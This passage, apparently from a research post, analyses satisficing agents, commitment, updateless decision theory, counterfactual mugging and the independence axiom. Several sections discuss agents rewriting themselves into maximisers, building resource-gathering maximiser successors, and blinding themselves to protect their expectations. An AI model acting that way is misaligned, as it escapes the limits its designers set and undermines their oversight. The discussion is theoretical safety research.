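Three of the policies pass. An updateless satisficer with no stored plan works out this table after the coin has landed. On heads, it might settle on the policy in the third row, assume it would have taken 12 on tails, and take 8. But if the coin had landed tails, it might have settled on the policy in the second row and taken 8 then too. Each choice belongs to an acceptable policy, but together they form the policy of taking 8 either way, which is worth 8. An agent that picks whichever acceptable policy is easiest at the moment would make this mistake every time if 8 were always the easier option.

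A satisficer that ignored the other branch would do better. It would take 12 on both branches, because 12 meets the threshold of 10 and 8 doesn't. The first section showed that such an agent needs no commitment when every branch offers an option worth at least $t$, as both do here. The updateless satisficer uses the same surplus twice, as does an agent that applies the local threshold at every node.

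Choosing at random is safe in this example. Suppose the agent picks one of the three acceptable policies with equal probability, and does so afresh on whichever branch it reaches. Two of the three policies take 12 on heads, and two take 12 on tails, so the agent's expected value is 2/3 × 12 + 1/3 × 8, or about 10.67. The harm comes from using a selection method that varies with the branch.

Random selection can still fail when the agent makes several choices in a row. Suppose it presses a left or right button twice and gets 12 if the presses match and nothing otherwise. A complete policy specifies the first press and the response to each possible first press, so there are eight policies, and four of them pass the threshold. One of these four is to press right first and then press right again whatever the first press was. If the agent has pressed left and then draws a new policy, it may draw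 this one and press right. Only three of the four acceptable policies call for pressing left again, so its overall expected value is 9. A satisficer that judged the second press by itself would match the first and get 12.

The agent could avoid this by storing the policy it chose. It could also use a fixed rule for choosing among acceptable policies, such as listing every policy in an order that doesn't depend on its observations and taking the first that passes, which gives the same policy each time without remembering anything. The proportional rule for aspiration-based agents also works in the two-branch example. Each branch can deliver between 8 and 12, and a target of 10 is halfway up that range. The agent therefore aims for 10 on each branch by choosing 12 or 8 with equal probability, and its policy has an expected value of 10.

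### What a predictor changes

Neither McClennen's theory nor the coin example involves anyone who predicts the agent's choices. The first section's result that only indifference can bring a plan below the threshold also assumed there was no predictor. Counterfactual mugging violates that assumption. Suppose Omega predicts perfectly and gives a satisficer 1,000 on heads if it predicts that the satisficer would pay 100 on tails, and the satisficer's threshold is 200. Before the toss, paying is worth 1/2 × 1,000 − 1/2 × 100 = 450 and refusing is worth 0, so only paying is acceptable.

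After tails, paying gives −100 and refusing gives 0. Both are below 200, so a take-the-best agent strictly prefers to refuse. Refusing raises the plan's value by 1/2 × 100 = 50 in the tails branch, but Omega will have predicted the refusal and withheld the prize, which lowers the value by 1/2 × 1,000 = 500. The policy's value therefore falls from 450 to 0.

A take-the-best satisficer misses its threshold in this way for every $t$ above 0 and up to 450. If $t$ is 0 or less, refusing is good enough, and if $t$ is above 450, no policy reaches it. The satisficer can't keep to its plan by breaking a tie, because it strictly prefers refusing. If it pays, it acts against that preference and faces Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice after all.

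Paying as planned is easier for a take-anything satisficer. It regards −100 and 0 as equally unsatisfactory, so paying doesn't go against any preference. It also doesn't have to pay every time. If Omega awards the prize with the same probability $q$ with which the agent would pay, the policy is worth 450 × $q$, which is at least 200 when $q$ is at least 4/9.

Carrying a promised value forward doesn't help here. If the agent counts on 1,000 from heads, it needs only −600 on tails to average 200. Refusing gives 0, well above −600, so it can refuse and still meet the promised value. But if it would refuse on tails, it wouldn't get the 1,000 on heads. An agent that faces predictors has to remember, or be able to work out again, what it planned to do, not just the value it expected.

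If Omega's predictions are imperfect, a satisficer can find both policies acceptable. Suppose Omega is right with probability $a$ whichever policy the agent has. Paying is then worth 500$a$ − 50 and refusing is worth 500(1 − $a$). A maximiser pays when $a$ is above 0.55. For a satisficer with a threshold of 200, both policies meet the threshold when $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.6, and only paying does when $a$ is above 0.6.

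Whether a resolute agent would have planned to pay depends on when it planned and which decision theory it used. Causal decision theory counts only the effects that a choice brings about. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent using it would commit to paying if asked before Omega scanned it to make the prediction, because the commitment would affect the scan. If asked after the scan but before the toss, the agent would refuse, because the prediction would already be fixed. A resolute agent that used causal decision theory to plan during that interval would therefore plan to refuse and then do so. An agent that uses evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about what Omega predicted, would agree to pay at any time before it saw the coin. UDT 1.1 would have the agent pay in every case, because the agent chooses its policy from its standpoint before the scan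 and treats Omega's prediction as depending on that policy.

Satisficing can also cause trouble with predictors. In the example with $10 and $20, a satisficer with a threshold of 10 accepts both "$10 either way" and "$20 either way". If it chooses between them at random each time it runs, the real and simulated agents disagree half the time, and its expected payment is only $7.50. Choosing a whole policy solved the problem for a maximiser, but a satisficer also needs a fixed rule for choosing among acceptable policies, and the simulated agent must use the same rule.

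### The dispute about independence

Some theorists think that updatelessness also undermines the independence axiom. In a comment from December 2022, quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, the researcher Scott Garrabrant writes that every argument for utility he knows of assumes or implies that an agent who observes something stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation went differently. An updateless agent goes on caring about them. He thinks the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to conclude that utility theory was wrong, and that they failed to notice.

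Dai traces UDT partly to doubts about the independence axiom. In a March 2026 comment, he recalls pointing out in 2009 that the axiom fails for indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. In his example, someone is copied while asleep and doesn't know on waking whether they are the original or the copy. Each can press a button for vaccine A, a button for vaccine B, or a button that gives A to the original and B to the copy. They want at least one of them to get a vaccine that works, so both should press the third button. Neither can say how good it is to get vaccine A without knowing what the other gets. Nesov then suggested that the problem extends to other kinds of uncertainty, and Dai wrote up UDT two months later. As far as Dai knows, what should replace his placeholder is still an open question.

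Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California. He would like California much better than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob already benefits so much from the chance of California. This violates independence, since adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their choice.

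Suppose Bob's satisfaction is 1 in Atlanta, 4 in Boston and 10 in California, and Alice's is 2 in Atlanta and 1 in the other two places. The couple ranks plans by multiplying Bob's expected satisfaction by Alice's, which favours plans where neither does much worse than the other. Without the job, Boston scores 4 × 1 = 4 and Atlanta scores 1 × 2 = 2. With an 80% chance of California, falling back on Atlanta scores 8.2 × 1.2 = 9.84 and falling back on Boston scores 8.8 × 1 = 8.8.

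If the job falls through, a trader might offer to let them switch to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant says they would decline, because they still take into account how well Bob would have done in California. He then supposes that they had never discussed Atlanta and Boston because they expected to go to California. They could still ask what they would have agreed to if they had thought about it in time, and go to Atlanta, whereas a resolute couple would need to have actually made the agreement.

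In reply, a critic suggested making the couple's utility depend on whether Bob got the job offer as well as on the city, so that Atlanta after a rejection is a different outcome from Atlanta after an acceptance. Thornley makes a similar point about the Allais choices, since getting nothing and feeling disappointed is a different outcome from just getting nothing. Independence may hold once the outcomes include these details.

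For Alice and Bob, though, the description of the outcome would have to include the odds of the offer as well as whether it came. With the numbers above, they prefer to fall back on Atlanta only if the chance of the job was more than 2/9. With a 10% chance they would fall back on Boston, even though the offer didn't come in either case. One can include the odds of an event that didn't happen, but Kendiukhov objects that if outcomes may include anything, no behaviour can violate the axiom, so it gives no guidance.

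Another reply is that only Alice and Bob as individuals have preferences. On this view, the couple's choice comes from a procedure for settling disagreements, which needn't obey axioms meant for a single agent. The critic who made this point cited a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s, and argued that only a sum of individual utilities can count as a group's preferences. Garrabrant asked whether Bob can have preferences if the couple can't, and he thinks it makes sense for individuals to treat their own competing wants as Alice and Bob treat each other. A third critic thought the couple should agree that Bob would compensate Alice if the job fell through. Garrabrant replied that he was assuming they had no efficient way to do that.

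The objection about couples doesn't apply to a threshold satisficer, because it is a single agent with a single scale of value. But the satisficer can't appeal to fairness, as Alice and Bob can.

Garrabrant's argument is stronger as an objection to one defence of independence than as a case against the axiom itself. Hammond's derivation assumes separability, which an updateless agent doesn't accept, so the derivation doesn't apply to it. The agent can still obey independence, as Dai's own algorithm does with its expected utilities. *On The Independence Axiom* also describes a 2012 argument by Benja Fallenstein about a perfect reasoner choosing among complete lookup tables, which is close to the updateless standpoint. Fallenstein argues that such a reasoner should satisfy independence, provided that the outcomes include everything that matters. A satisficer that adopts the updateless standpoint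 therefore still has to defend its threshold on other grounds.

### Whether it is rational, whether agents would adopt it, and whether to build it

Disputes about UDT often confuse whether paying Omega is rational with whether it is good to be an agent that pays. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz separates these questions in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticises a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that is related to UDT. In his example, one of two transparent boxes contains $1,000, and the other contains a million dollars if a predictor expected the person to take only that box. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both, because this always yields $1,000 more than taking one. But almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that taking one box is rational, since they judge a pattern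 of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. Schwarz concludes that irrational people do better in such cases.

In another post, Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of plans, and rationally implementable if the agent could rationally make each of the choices in it. In the coin example, "A on heads" is both, since A is one of the acceptable options on heads. "B on heads" is implementable but not choosable. In counterfactual mugging, the plan to pay is choosable. On the ordinary view, a take-anything satisficer can rationally implement it, but a take-the-best satisficer can't. Schwarz gives a case in which an attractive form of causal decision theory also makes a plan choosable but not implementable.

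*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a way around the dispute by attributing the difficult recommendations to a consideration outside decision theory, something like cooperating with one's past self. The recommendations stay the same, but nobody has to claim that they maximise anything at the moment of choice. McClennen's idea of cooperation between selves is similar, and Thoma's objection to it also applies here.

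Whether agents would adopt an updateless policy depends on what they can gain. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an incentive for agents whose wishes conflict over time to modify themselves, and treats this as a risk in advanced AI systems. A sophisticated satisficer that foresees counterfactual mugging expects to end up with 0, so before Omega's scan it strictly prefers to become an agent that pays. After tails, a take-the-best satisficer has no wish to change. It would therefore come to honour commitments made from now on, but not all the commitments it would once have liked to make.

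An agent that has made the change might not keep it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski argues that a desirable property usually can't be expected to survive self-modification unless the other features of the agent that support it survive too. This is a particular problem for satisficers. In the coin example, a resolute satisficer could turn itself into one that settles ties by an even random draw, and its policy would still meet its threshold. It is indifferent between keeping its resolve and replacing it with the random draw, so it could lose its resolve for the same reason that it used to abandon its plans.

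Dai's post begins with the question of what S should be, which is a question for the agent's designer. A designer who expects the agent to meet Omega chooses before the toss and usually before the prediction, so even someone who thinks it rational to refuse after tails has a reason to build an agent that pays.

A designer also has reason to be cautious about UDT, because it can be rational under UDT to carry out a threat at a loss if a reputation for doing so makes it rarely necessary. Suppose an owner loses 10 from a theft and another 30 from taking revenge. If thieves strike half the time when the owner is forgiving but only one time in twenty when the owner takes revenge, the average loss is 5 with forgiveness and 2 with revenge. The updateless agent takes revenge, and in the one case in twenty it does a good deal of damage that no longer prevents anything. If a satisficer's threshold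 allows an expected loss of 5, forgiveness is acceptable too, and the designer can supply a rule that prefers the gentler of two acceptable policies.

If nobody predicts the agent, a designer may have little use for the updateless standpoint. In the coin example, an agent gets 10.5 without it by planning before the toss and remembering its plan. The standpoint is useful when the agent had no chance to plan, as with the satisficer that wakes up after the toss. Even then, the designer must decide which earlier beliefs the agent should use and give it a rule for choosing among acceptable policies, and the agent must have both in its memory or code when it wakes.

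## Which faults of a satisficer does commitment leave in place?

Commitment makes a satisficer carry out the plan it picked but doesn't affect which plan it picks. Suppose the threshold is 10, and a fair coin decides which prizes the agent can choose from: 12 or 11.5 on heads, and 9 or 8.75 on tails. Taking 12 on heads and 9 on tails has an expected value of 10.5. Taking 11.5 on heads and 8.75 on tails has an expected value of 10.125 and gives a smaller prize however the coin lands. Both plans exceed the threshold, so a resolute satisficer may adopt the second and keep to it.

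A satisficer that uses its plan only to break ties does slightly better. On tails, both 9 and 8.75 are below 10, so under take-the-best it strictly prefers 9. It therefore drops that part of the plan, which raises the value of its policy to 10.25. On heads, 12 and 11.5 both pass, so it follows the plan and takes 11.5. Without a plan, it might have taken 12.

### A sure loss that commitment allows

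The plan 12/9 dominates 11.5/8.75, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. Kendiukhov's sequel to *On The Independence Axiom* gives committed agents a guarantee that depends on this relation, stated as Theorem 7 in a technical appendix that Kendiukhov describes as not yet verified. The theorem covers an agent that foresees every offer in a finite decision tree, scores complete plans by any rule that always prefers a dominating plan to the one it dominates, and carries out a plan with the top score. Such an agent can't suffer a sure loss. If it could have refused every offer, its trades won't leave it worse off in every case than refusing would have.

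If the chosen plan did worse than refusing in every case, the rule would have ranked refusing higher, so the chosen plan couldn't have had the top score. This argument doesn't require the agent to rank gambles by expected utility, so many agents that violate independence are also guaranteed to avoid such an outcome if they keep to their plans.

Commitment doesn't stop a threshold satisficer from accepting a sure loss. Suppose its threshold is 10 and it holds a gamble on a fair coin that pays 12 on heads and 9 on tails. Before the toss, a trader offers to swap this for a gamble that pays 11.5 on heads and 8.75 on tails. Both gambles have expected values above 10, so the satisficer's rule treats them as equally good. A resolute satisficer may plan to accept the swap, do so, and end up 0.5 worse off on heads or 0.25 worse off on tails. Unlike the independence money pump, which works by getting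 an agent to abandon its plan, this trade exploits an agent that follows its plan. In a single decision tree that the agent foresees, the trader can take at most the gamble's surplus over the threshold on average, which is 0.5 here but would be 1,000.5 if the gamble paid 1,012 or 1,009.

Whether choosing a dominated option is a fault depends on what the agent cares about. Chris Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* contrasts two people who sometimes pass up the better option. Suzy does so because something good enough gets her what she really wants. Mary wants as much good as she can get, but gives some up for something else she cares about. If 11.5/8.75 takes less effort, Mary may have a reason to choose it, and it counts as dominated only because the payoffs leave out the effort. Suzy and a threshold satisficer need no such reason. The satisficer has lost nothing by its own rule, so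 only someone who wants more of what the payoffs measure, such as the agent's designer, has grounds to complain.

### Discarding dominated plans first

A designer could have the agent discard every dominated plan and then accept any remaining plan with an expected value of at least $t$. In a finite tree, this never removes all the acceptable plans, because any dominated plan is dominated by some undominated plan whose expected value is at least as high. The agent is also guaranteed to avoid a sure loss, since no available plan does better than the chosen one in every case.

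But the filter takes away much of what makes the agent a satisficer. If every outcome is certain, 12 dominates 10, so only the best plan survives and the threshold has no effect. In the tree with four prizes, only 12/9 survives. The agent can still choose between plans only when each does better than the other in some case. If seizing more resources would raise the payoff in every case, the filter requires the agent to seize them, although leaving such gains alone was part of a satisficer's appeal.

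A narrower filter would discard only plans dominated by refusing every offer. It would stop the trader's swap but would still let the agent take a sure 10 over a sure 12. It wouldn't help an agent that starts with nothing and has to choose between 12/9 and 11.5/8.75, because both are better than nothing.

A trader can get around either filter by offering slightly more on one outcome. Suppose the trader offers to swap the 12/9 gamble for one that pays 11 on heads and 9.01 on tails. Neither gamble dominates the other, because the new one pays 1 less on heads but 0.01 more on tails. Its expected value is 10.005, which still meets the threshold. The swap costs the agent 0.495 on average, more than the 0.375 it would lose in the swap that the filters block.

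### What an undominated plan maximises

Statisticians have studied undominated procedures since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald proved the first complete class theorems. In a finite decision tree, if no other plan or random choice among plans dominates a given plan, then that plan has the highest expected value under some assignment of probabilities that gives every case a nonzero probability.

When there are only two cases, heads and tails, we can draw each plan as a point, with its payoff on heads along one axis and its payoff on tails along the other. The plans and their mixtures fill a polygon. An undominated plan lies on the polygon's upper right edge, where a downward-sloping line can touch the polygon without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the probabilities for which no other plan has a higher expected payoff.

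The filter has to compare each plan with mixtures of other plans, because comparing only single plans would keep some plans that are never best. Suppose the agent can choose 16/8, 8/16 or 11/11. Neither of the first two plans dominates 11/11, but tossing a second coin to choose between them gives an average of 12 however the first coin lands. Whatever the probabilities, one of those two plans is worth at least 12, so 11/11 is never the best plan.

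A resolute satisficer with a full filter is still not a maximiser. The probabilities in the theorem are fitted to the agent's choice afterwards, and they needn't be the agent's own. For example, 11/9.01 is at least as good as 12/9 only if the chance of heads is 1/101 or less. An agent that picks 11/9.01 behaves like a maximiser who thinks heads very unlikely, although it believes that the coin is fair. In its next decision tree, it might pick a plan that is best only if heads is almost certain. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) makes a similar point about utilities. Any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, because some utility function ranks that history above all others.

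### Would a satisficer adopt resoluteness?

AI Impacts also lists four conditions for an agent to repair an inconsistency in its preferences without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the problem, the realistic loss must be large enough to deserve attention, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent, and it must be able to change itself.

A satisficer often fails the third condition. In the coin example, a satisficer that takes the 10 on heads no more than half the time already has a policy that meets its threshold, so it has no reason to become resolute, even though it would gain by its own measure. A satisficer that takes the 10 more often strictly prefers to become resolute if it predicts its own habits, which a naive satisficer doesn't. Once the coin has landed heads, no satisficer has this reason to become resolute.

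BruceyB described nearly the same case in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Sally the Satisficer, whose target is 9 paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns that down, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and expect exactly 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

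Sally could have become resolute instead. A plan to refuse the 9 and take the 10 is also worth 9, so her rule gives her no reason to prefer either change. Another commenter remarked that an updateless satisficer chooses whole strategies anyway, and Armstrong concluded that it would behave like a maximiser. A third replied that it stays closer to the original agent, because it still uses its old rule for breaking ties when several strategies pass. The third commenter is right, and the same holds for resolute satisficers. The difference doesn't show in Sally's game because only one strategy reaches 9. If the host also offered 12 after the 10, holding out for the 10 would be worth 9 and holding out for the 12 would be worth 10. A resolute Sally could stop at 10 paperclips, but a maximiser would wait for 12.

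Armstrong had also tried to design an agent that keeps satisfying its threshold over time. He found that an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold will blind itself or switch itself off once it reaches the threshold, so that it can't learn anything that would lower its expectation. In the coin example, such an agent would arrange to receive 12 on heads and then avoid finding out how the coin landed, because seeing tails would lower its expectation to 9. An agent that carries a promised value has no such motive, because the promised value also falls to 9 on tails.

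### Handing the task to a maximiser

Armstrong's main argument in the 2011 post, which doesn't depend on a case like Sally's, is that if a satisficer has a strategy that passes its threshold, turning itself into a maximiser passes too. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so having a maximiser pursue the goal is worth at least as much, in expectation, as having an otherwise equivalent satisficer pursue it. (Armstrong sets aside cases where others penalise an agent for being a maximiser.) For an agent that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be much easier than carrying out a complicated strategy. One commenter thought the more likely danger was that the satisficer would build a maximising "minion", which might go on gathering resources after the satisficer had what it wanted.

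A satisficer that becomes a maximiser is hard to change back. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes the threshold as a step function of expected utility, 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. Because the step never goes down, a satisficer accepts whatever a maximiser would choose, but a maximiser won't accept everything a satisficer does. If a satisficer has a hundred chances to become a maximiser, and its tie-breaking rule gives it a 1% chance of accepting each time, it has about a 63% chance of becoming one. It would then refuse to change back whenever that lowered its expected utility.

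Yudkowsky and Armstrong disagree about how stable satisficers are. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an expected-utility satisficer reflectively consistent, because it will approve of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it may also approve of building a maximiser. In *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong denies that satisficers are even reflectively consistent, because in some situations a satisficer prefers to become a maximiser. Sally is in such a situation, since a successor like her would miss the target.

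Resoluteness settles this disagreement in favour of consistency. If any plan reaches $t$, a resolute satisficer can expect a resolute successor to find one and follow it, so it never has to choose a maximising successor, at least where nobody predicts its choices. But a maximising successor also reaches $t$, so the satisficer may still choose one, and resoluteness doesn't make it stable.

Commitment can protect a plan that is already under way. The agent can choose whether to rewrite itself, so a plan can specify that it does the work itself and leaves its own code alone. Replacing itself halfway through would then violate the plan. An agent that carries a promised value has a more flexible test for successors. If its promise on heads is 11, it can accept a successor that takes 12 or 10 with equal probability, but must reject one that always takes 10. It can also accept a maximiser, which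 would take 12, so a promise gives less protection against delegation than a complete plan does.

Commitment does not constrain the agent's initial choice of plan, when "build a maximiser" is one acceptable plan among others. A resolute satisficer that happens to choose it will carry it out. Adding a rule that discards dominated plans can make this worse. If a maximising successor would achieve more value in every case, even after subtracting the resources used to build it, then delegating dominates every plan in which the agent does the work itself. The rule would then require the satisficer to delegate, which was previously only permitted.

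A ceiling on expected value gives the agent a reason to reject a maximising successor. The doubly bounded satisficer in *not all non maximisers become maximisers* accepts only policies whose expected utility lies between two limits. With limits of 10 and 10.3 in the coin example, it would reject the maximising successor, which would get 10.5. But like the agents that aim for a target on average, it could still stay within the limits by mixing an extremely optimised policy with a deliberately inefficient one, as Armstrong acknowledges in *Agents that don't become maximisers*.

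The ceiling can also produce strange plans. In one of Armstrong's examples, the prizes are 0, 5 and 10, one of them disappears at random, and the agent must average between 4 and 6. Every fixed policy that ranks the prizes consistently averages less than 4 or more than 6. An agent that must decide in advance which prize to take from each pair, without randomizing, can therefore accept only circular choices, such as taking 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, which averages 5.

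## When should a committed agent reopen its plan?

Following a plan without reevaluating it is harmless if the plan already covers what the agent later learns. It can be harmful if something happens that the agent never considered, because the plan then rests on a false picture of the situation.

### Fixed actions and full plans

A commitment wastes information if it is a list of actions to carry out whatever happens, but not if it is a full plan with an action for each thing the agent might observe.

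Suppose an agent runs a stall on Saturday and can stock either ice cream or umbrellas. Ice cream earns 16 if it is dry and 4 if it is wet, while umbrellas earn 4 if dry and 16 if wet. Dry and wet are equally likely, and a free forecast on Friday night is right three times in four. An agent committed to ice cream gets 10 on average, with or without the forecast. An agent that plans to stock whichever item suits the forecast gets 3/4 × 16 + 1/4 × 4 = 13. If the threshold is 12, only the plan that uses the forecast meets it.

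If the threshold is 10, a satisficer may adopt the plan to sell ice cream whatever the forecast. But if it uses its plan only to break ties, it won't follow that plan after a forecast of rain, because selling ice cream is then worth 7 and selling umbrellas is worth 13.

### When free information does harm

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value an ordinary maximiser can get. The proof assumes that the observation shows which of several exclusive possibilities is true, that observing doesn't affect the payoffs, that every earlier option remains open, and that the agent can respond differently to different observations. Wakker showed in 1988 that the guarantee can fail for an agent that violates independence and hasn't committed to a plan, so such an agent may prefer to avoid free information.

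The coin example shows how this happens to a satisficer. If it must choose between A and B before seeing the coin, it chooses A, and its policy is worth 10.5. If it can look first and always takes B when it sees heads, its policy is worth 9.5, so a sophisticated take-the-best satisficer with this habit would refuse to look.

According to Theorem 8 in the unverified appendix to Kendiukhov's *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, commitment removes the problem. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance can always choose to ignore the information, so the offer to look only adds to the policies available to it. The theorem requires that ignoring the information lead to exactly the same prospects as never having received it. This condition fails if, for example, a trader withdraws an offer on hearing that the agent has looked. The theorem also requires that the agent's score for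 a policy not depend on which other policies are available. A threshold satisficer meets this second condition because it compares expected value with a fixed number.

For a satisficer, though, the guarantee covers only its capped score. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the agent can take a sure 13 or a gamble that pays 12 on heads and 6 on tails. Without information, only the sure 13 passes. If the agent can see the coin first, it may instead plan to take the gamble on heads and the 13 on tails. That plan also passes, but it is worth 12.5, which is less than the 13 it would have received without the information.

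### An event the plan left out

A full plan covers only the events that the agent thought of. Suppose the satisficer in the coin example gets heads and then discovers that the coin has two heads. Its local threshold of 11 was meant to compensate for getting 9 on tails, but tails was never possible.

The agent could keep its plan and take A. It could plan again from its current position, where A and B both meet the threshold. Or it could ask what it would have planned at the start if it had thought of two-headed coins. Suppose it would have given them a probability of 1/10. A plan to take A after heads on a fair coin and B after discovering a two-headed coin is worth 0.45 × 12 + 0.45 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 10.45, so it may take B. It could take B whatever the probability, because the plan for a fair coin averages more than 10 and B adds a branch worth exactly 10.

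All three rules give the agent at least 10, so it matters little which one it follows. The rules lead to different choices if the false belief made the plan too lax. Suppose the agent planned to take B because it believed that tails would pay 10. When the coin lands heads, it learns that somebody had cut the prize on tails to 9, a possibility it had never considered.

| Rule | Two-headed coin, plan was A | Prize on tails cut to 9, plan was B |
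|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | A | B, for a policy worth 9.5 |
| Plan again from now | A or B | A or B |
| Do what one would have planned | A or B | A, for a policy worth 10.5 |

Only the last rule reliably protects the agent against the cut. A satisficer using it must also keep the rest of its old plan fixed and change only the part that deals with the discovery. Otherwise it could justify taking B after a cut by appealing to a different plan, which was to take A if the prize was still 10 and B if somebody had cut it. That plan would have met the threshold if a cut had a probability of 2/3 or less. But the agent was in fact going to take B if the prize was still 10, so it can't use a surplus from that case to justify taking B now.

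### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, study this question for updateless agents. They distinguish learning which of several known possibilities is true from becoming aware of a new possibility. A closed-minded agent ignores new possibilities and keeps its plan, which may leave it without guidance if it discovers that the planned action is impossible. An open-minded agent works out the probabilities it should have started with, had it been aware of the new possibility, and follows the plan that would have been best given those probabilities.

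Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent moves first, but can predict her policy perfectly. If her policy is to keep going whatever happens, a normal opponent swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when the opponent keeps going, the opponent keeps going and she gets −1. If they crash, she gets −10. Alice therefore plans never to swerve. Then she sees her opponent keep going, and realizes for the first time that some opponents might never swerve. If she should have given such opponents a probability above 1/10, her plan had an expected value below −1, and a plan to swerve would have been better.

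An open-minded Alice swerves, so a normal opponent can exploit her by driving on to make her aware of the other kind of opponent. Macé and colleagues also describe a version that revises its plan only when doing so doesn't expose it to exploitation. They prefer the exploitable version, because the unexploitable one can require Alice to follow a plan she now thinks was bad from the start.

One commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in contests where the firmer commitment wins. Another worried that agents would compete to do unexpected things so that others would become aware of those actions and give way. The reply was that others can gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know at the outset. This answers the charge that the agent is choosing badly, but others still have an incentive to threaten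 it.

A satisficer with a modest threshold is less exposed. If the threshold is −1, a plan to swerve whenever the opponent keeps going meets it no matter how many opponents never swerve. A satisficer that adopted this plan would never need to reopen it, but one that planned never to swerve would need to reopen its plan if opponents who never swerve were common enough.

### When reconsidering is worth the trouble

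An agent that stopped after every surprise to work out what it should have planned would get little benefit from planning, because working this out takes time. According to Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), people form intentions for the future because they have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate their activities, and intentions wouldn't help if people kept reconsidering them.

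Even a committed agent should reconsider after some discoveries, such as finding out that the planned action is impossible. Finding another reason to do what one already intends doesn't call for reconsideration. Other cases fall in between, such as arriving at the theatre to find that tickets cost more than expected or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Bratman asks whether reconsidering would change the person's mind and, if so, whether the gain would outweigh the trouble of reconsidering. Sometimes it is reasonable to go to the theatre without reconsidering, even though one would have chosen the concert after some thought.

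People usually can't work out each time whether to reopen a plan, so they rely on habits. Bratman counts a habit of reconsidering as reasonable if its expected long-term effect on the person's desires is above an appropriate threshold. If a reasonable habit leads someone not to reconsider an intention, it is reasonable to act on that intention. He limits this defence to cases where the person hasn't stopped to deliberate. He attributes to McClennen a version without this limit, which he thinks is wrong for reflective people but conjectures may be more suitable for designing artificial planners with limited resources.

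Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* discusses a planning system that Bratman and two computer scientists designed in the 1980s. By default, the system ignores options that conflict with its current plan, but a separate component can let one through for deliberation. Cariani points out that this component has to use less computation than deliberation, or the system might as well deliberate about everything. It therefore can't predict perfectly which options the system would choose after deliberating. He proposes reopening a plan when a conflicting option looks valuable enough in some respect that takes almost no computation to check.

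A satisficer shouldn't use that test, because a better alternative gives it no reason to leave a plan that still meets its threshold. It should watch for news that makes its plan worse. One easy check is whether the rest of the plan is still worth what the agent promised at that point. For example, the agent should reopen its plan if A turns out to be worth less than the promised 11. But this check doesn't detect the cut prize, because the agent promised 10 on heads and B is still worth 10. The agent therefore also has to reopen its plan when it learns that another branch would have contributed less than it assumed. If the agent learns that the coin is two-headed, the plan passes both checks. The agent doesn't need to reopen it, since doing so would only allow it to take B.

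People can change their minds without new information. The philosopher Richard Holton considers people who resolve to stop smoking and later judge that they should have one last cigarette. According to *Weakness of will as intention-violation*, Holton holds that someone who revises an intention is weak-willed only if they should not have revised it. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) reports his view that the smoker shouldn't revise because a resolution gives a person reasons to avoid reconsidering. The paper gives a different reason, that the smoker should take their earlier self's disagreement seriously.

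On either view, the coin landing heads is no reason for a satisficer to reconsider, since its earlier self knew this might happen and planned for it. But it should reconsider if it learns that the coin has two heads, because the earlier self would have agreed that the plan rested on a mistake, and so reopening the plan doesn't go against the earlier self's judgment.

### Which earlier self binds the agent?

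An agent that asks what it would have planned must also choose the time from which it imagines planning. This choice matters most for updateless agents, since they can go back to a standpoint long before the problem arose. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a 2024 post by Demski, argues that going back too far can stop an agent from learning.

An agent that starts out knowing almost nothing has to take many strange possibilities seriously. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to being in a world ruled by lizards, who will reward it greatly if its policy in every world is to act only on what it knows at the time. But the agent lives on Earth, where Omega asks it for $100 because a coin landed tails. If the lizards' reward is large enough, an updateless agent refuses to pay Omega, however much evidence it has that there are no lizards. An agent that updated on that evidence would stop caring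 about the lizards.

Demski proposes letting the standpoint move forward. At any time, the agent chooses the policy that looks best given what it knew at some earlier time, and that earlier time advances without limit. The agent can still pay Omega soon after the toss, but it eventually takes every fact into account. If Omega returned every week to ask for another $100 based on the same toss, the agent would at some point stop paying.

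An imagined critic in the post objects that an agent like this is dynamically inconsistent and would want to rewrite itself to never update. Demski answers that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and two co-authors later sketched basic results about when agents keep their properties, covering several versions of updateless decision theory.

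A moving standpoint also limits how long a satisficer's plans can last. When the standpoint passes the toss, the agent treats heads as settled, its promise drops from 11 to 10, and it may take B. If the agent sees the coin on Monday and chooses on Friday, the standpoint has to lag by more than four days, or the agent will judge the options afresh.

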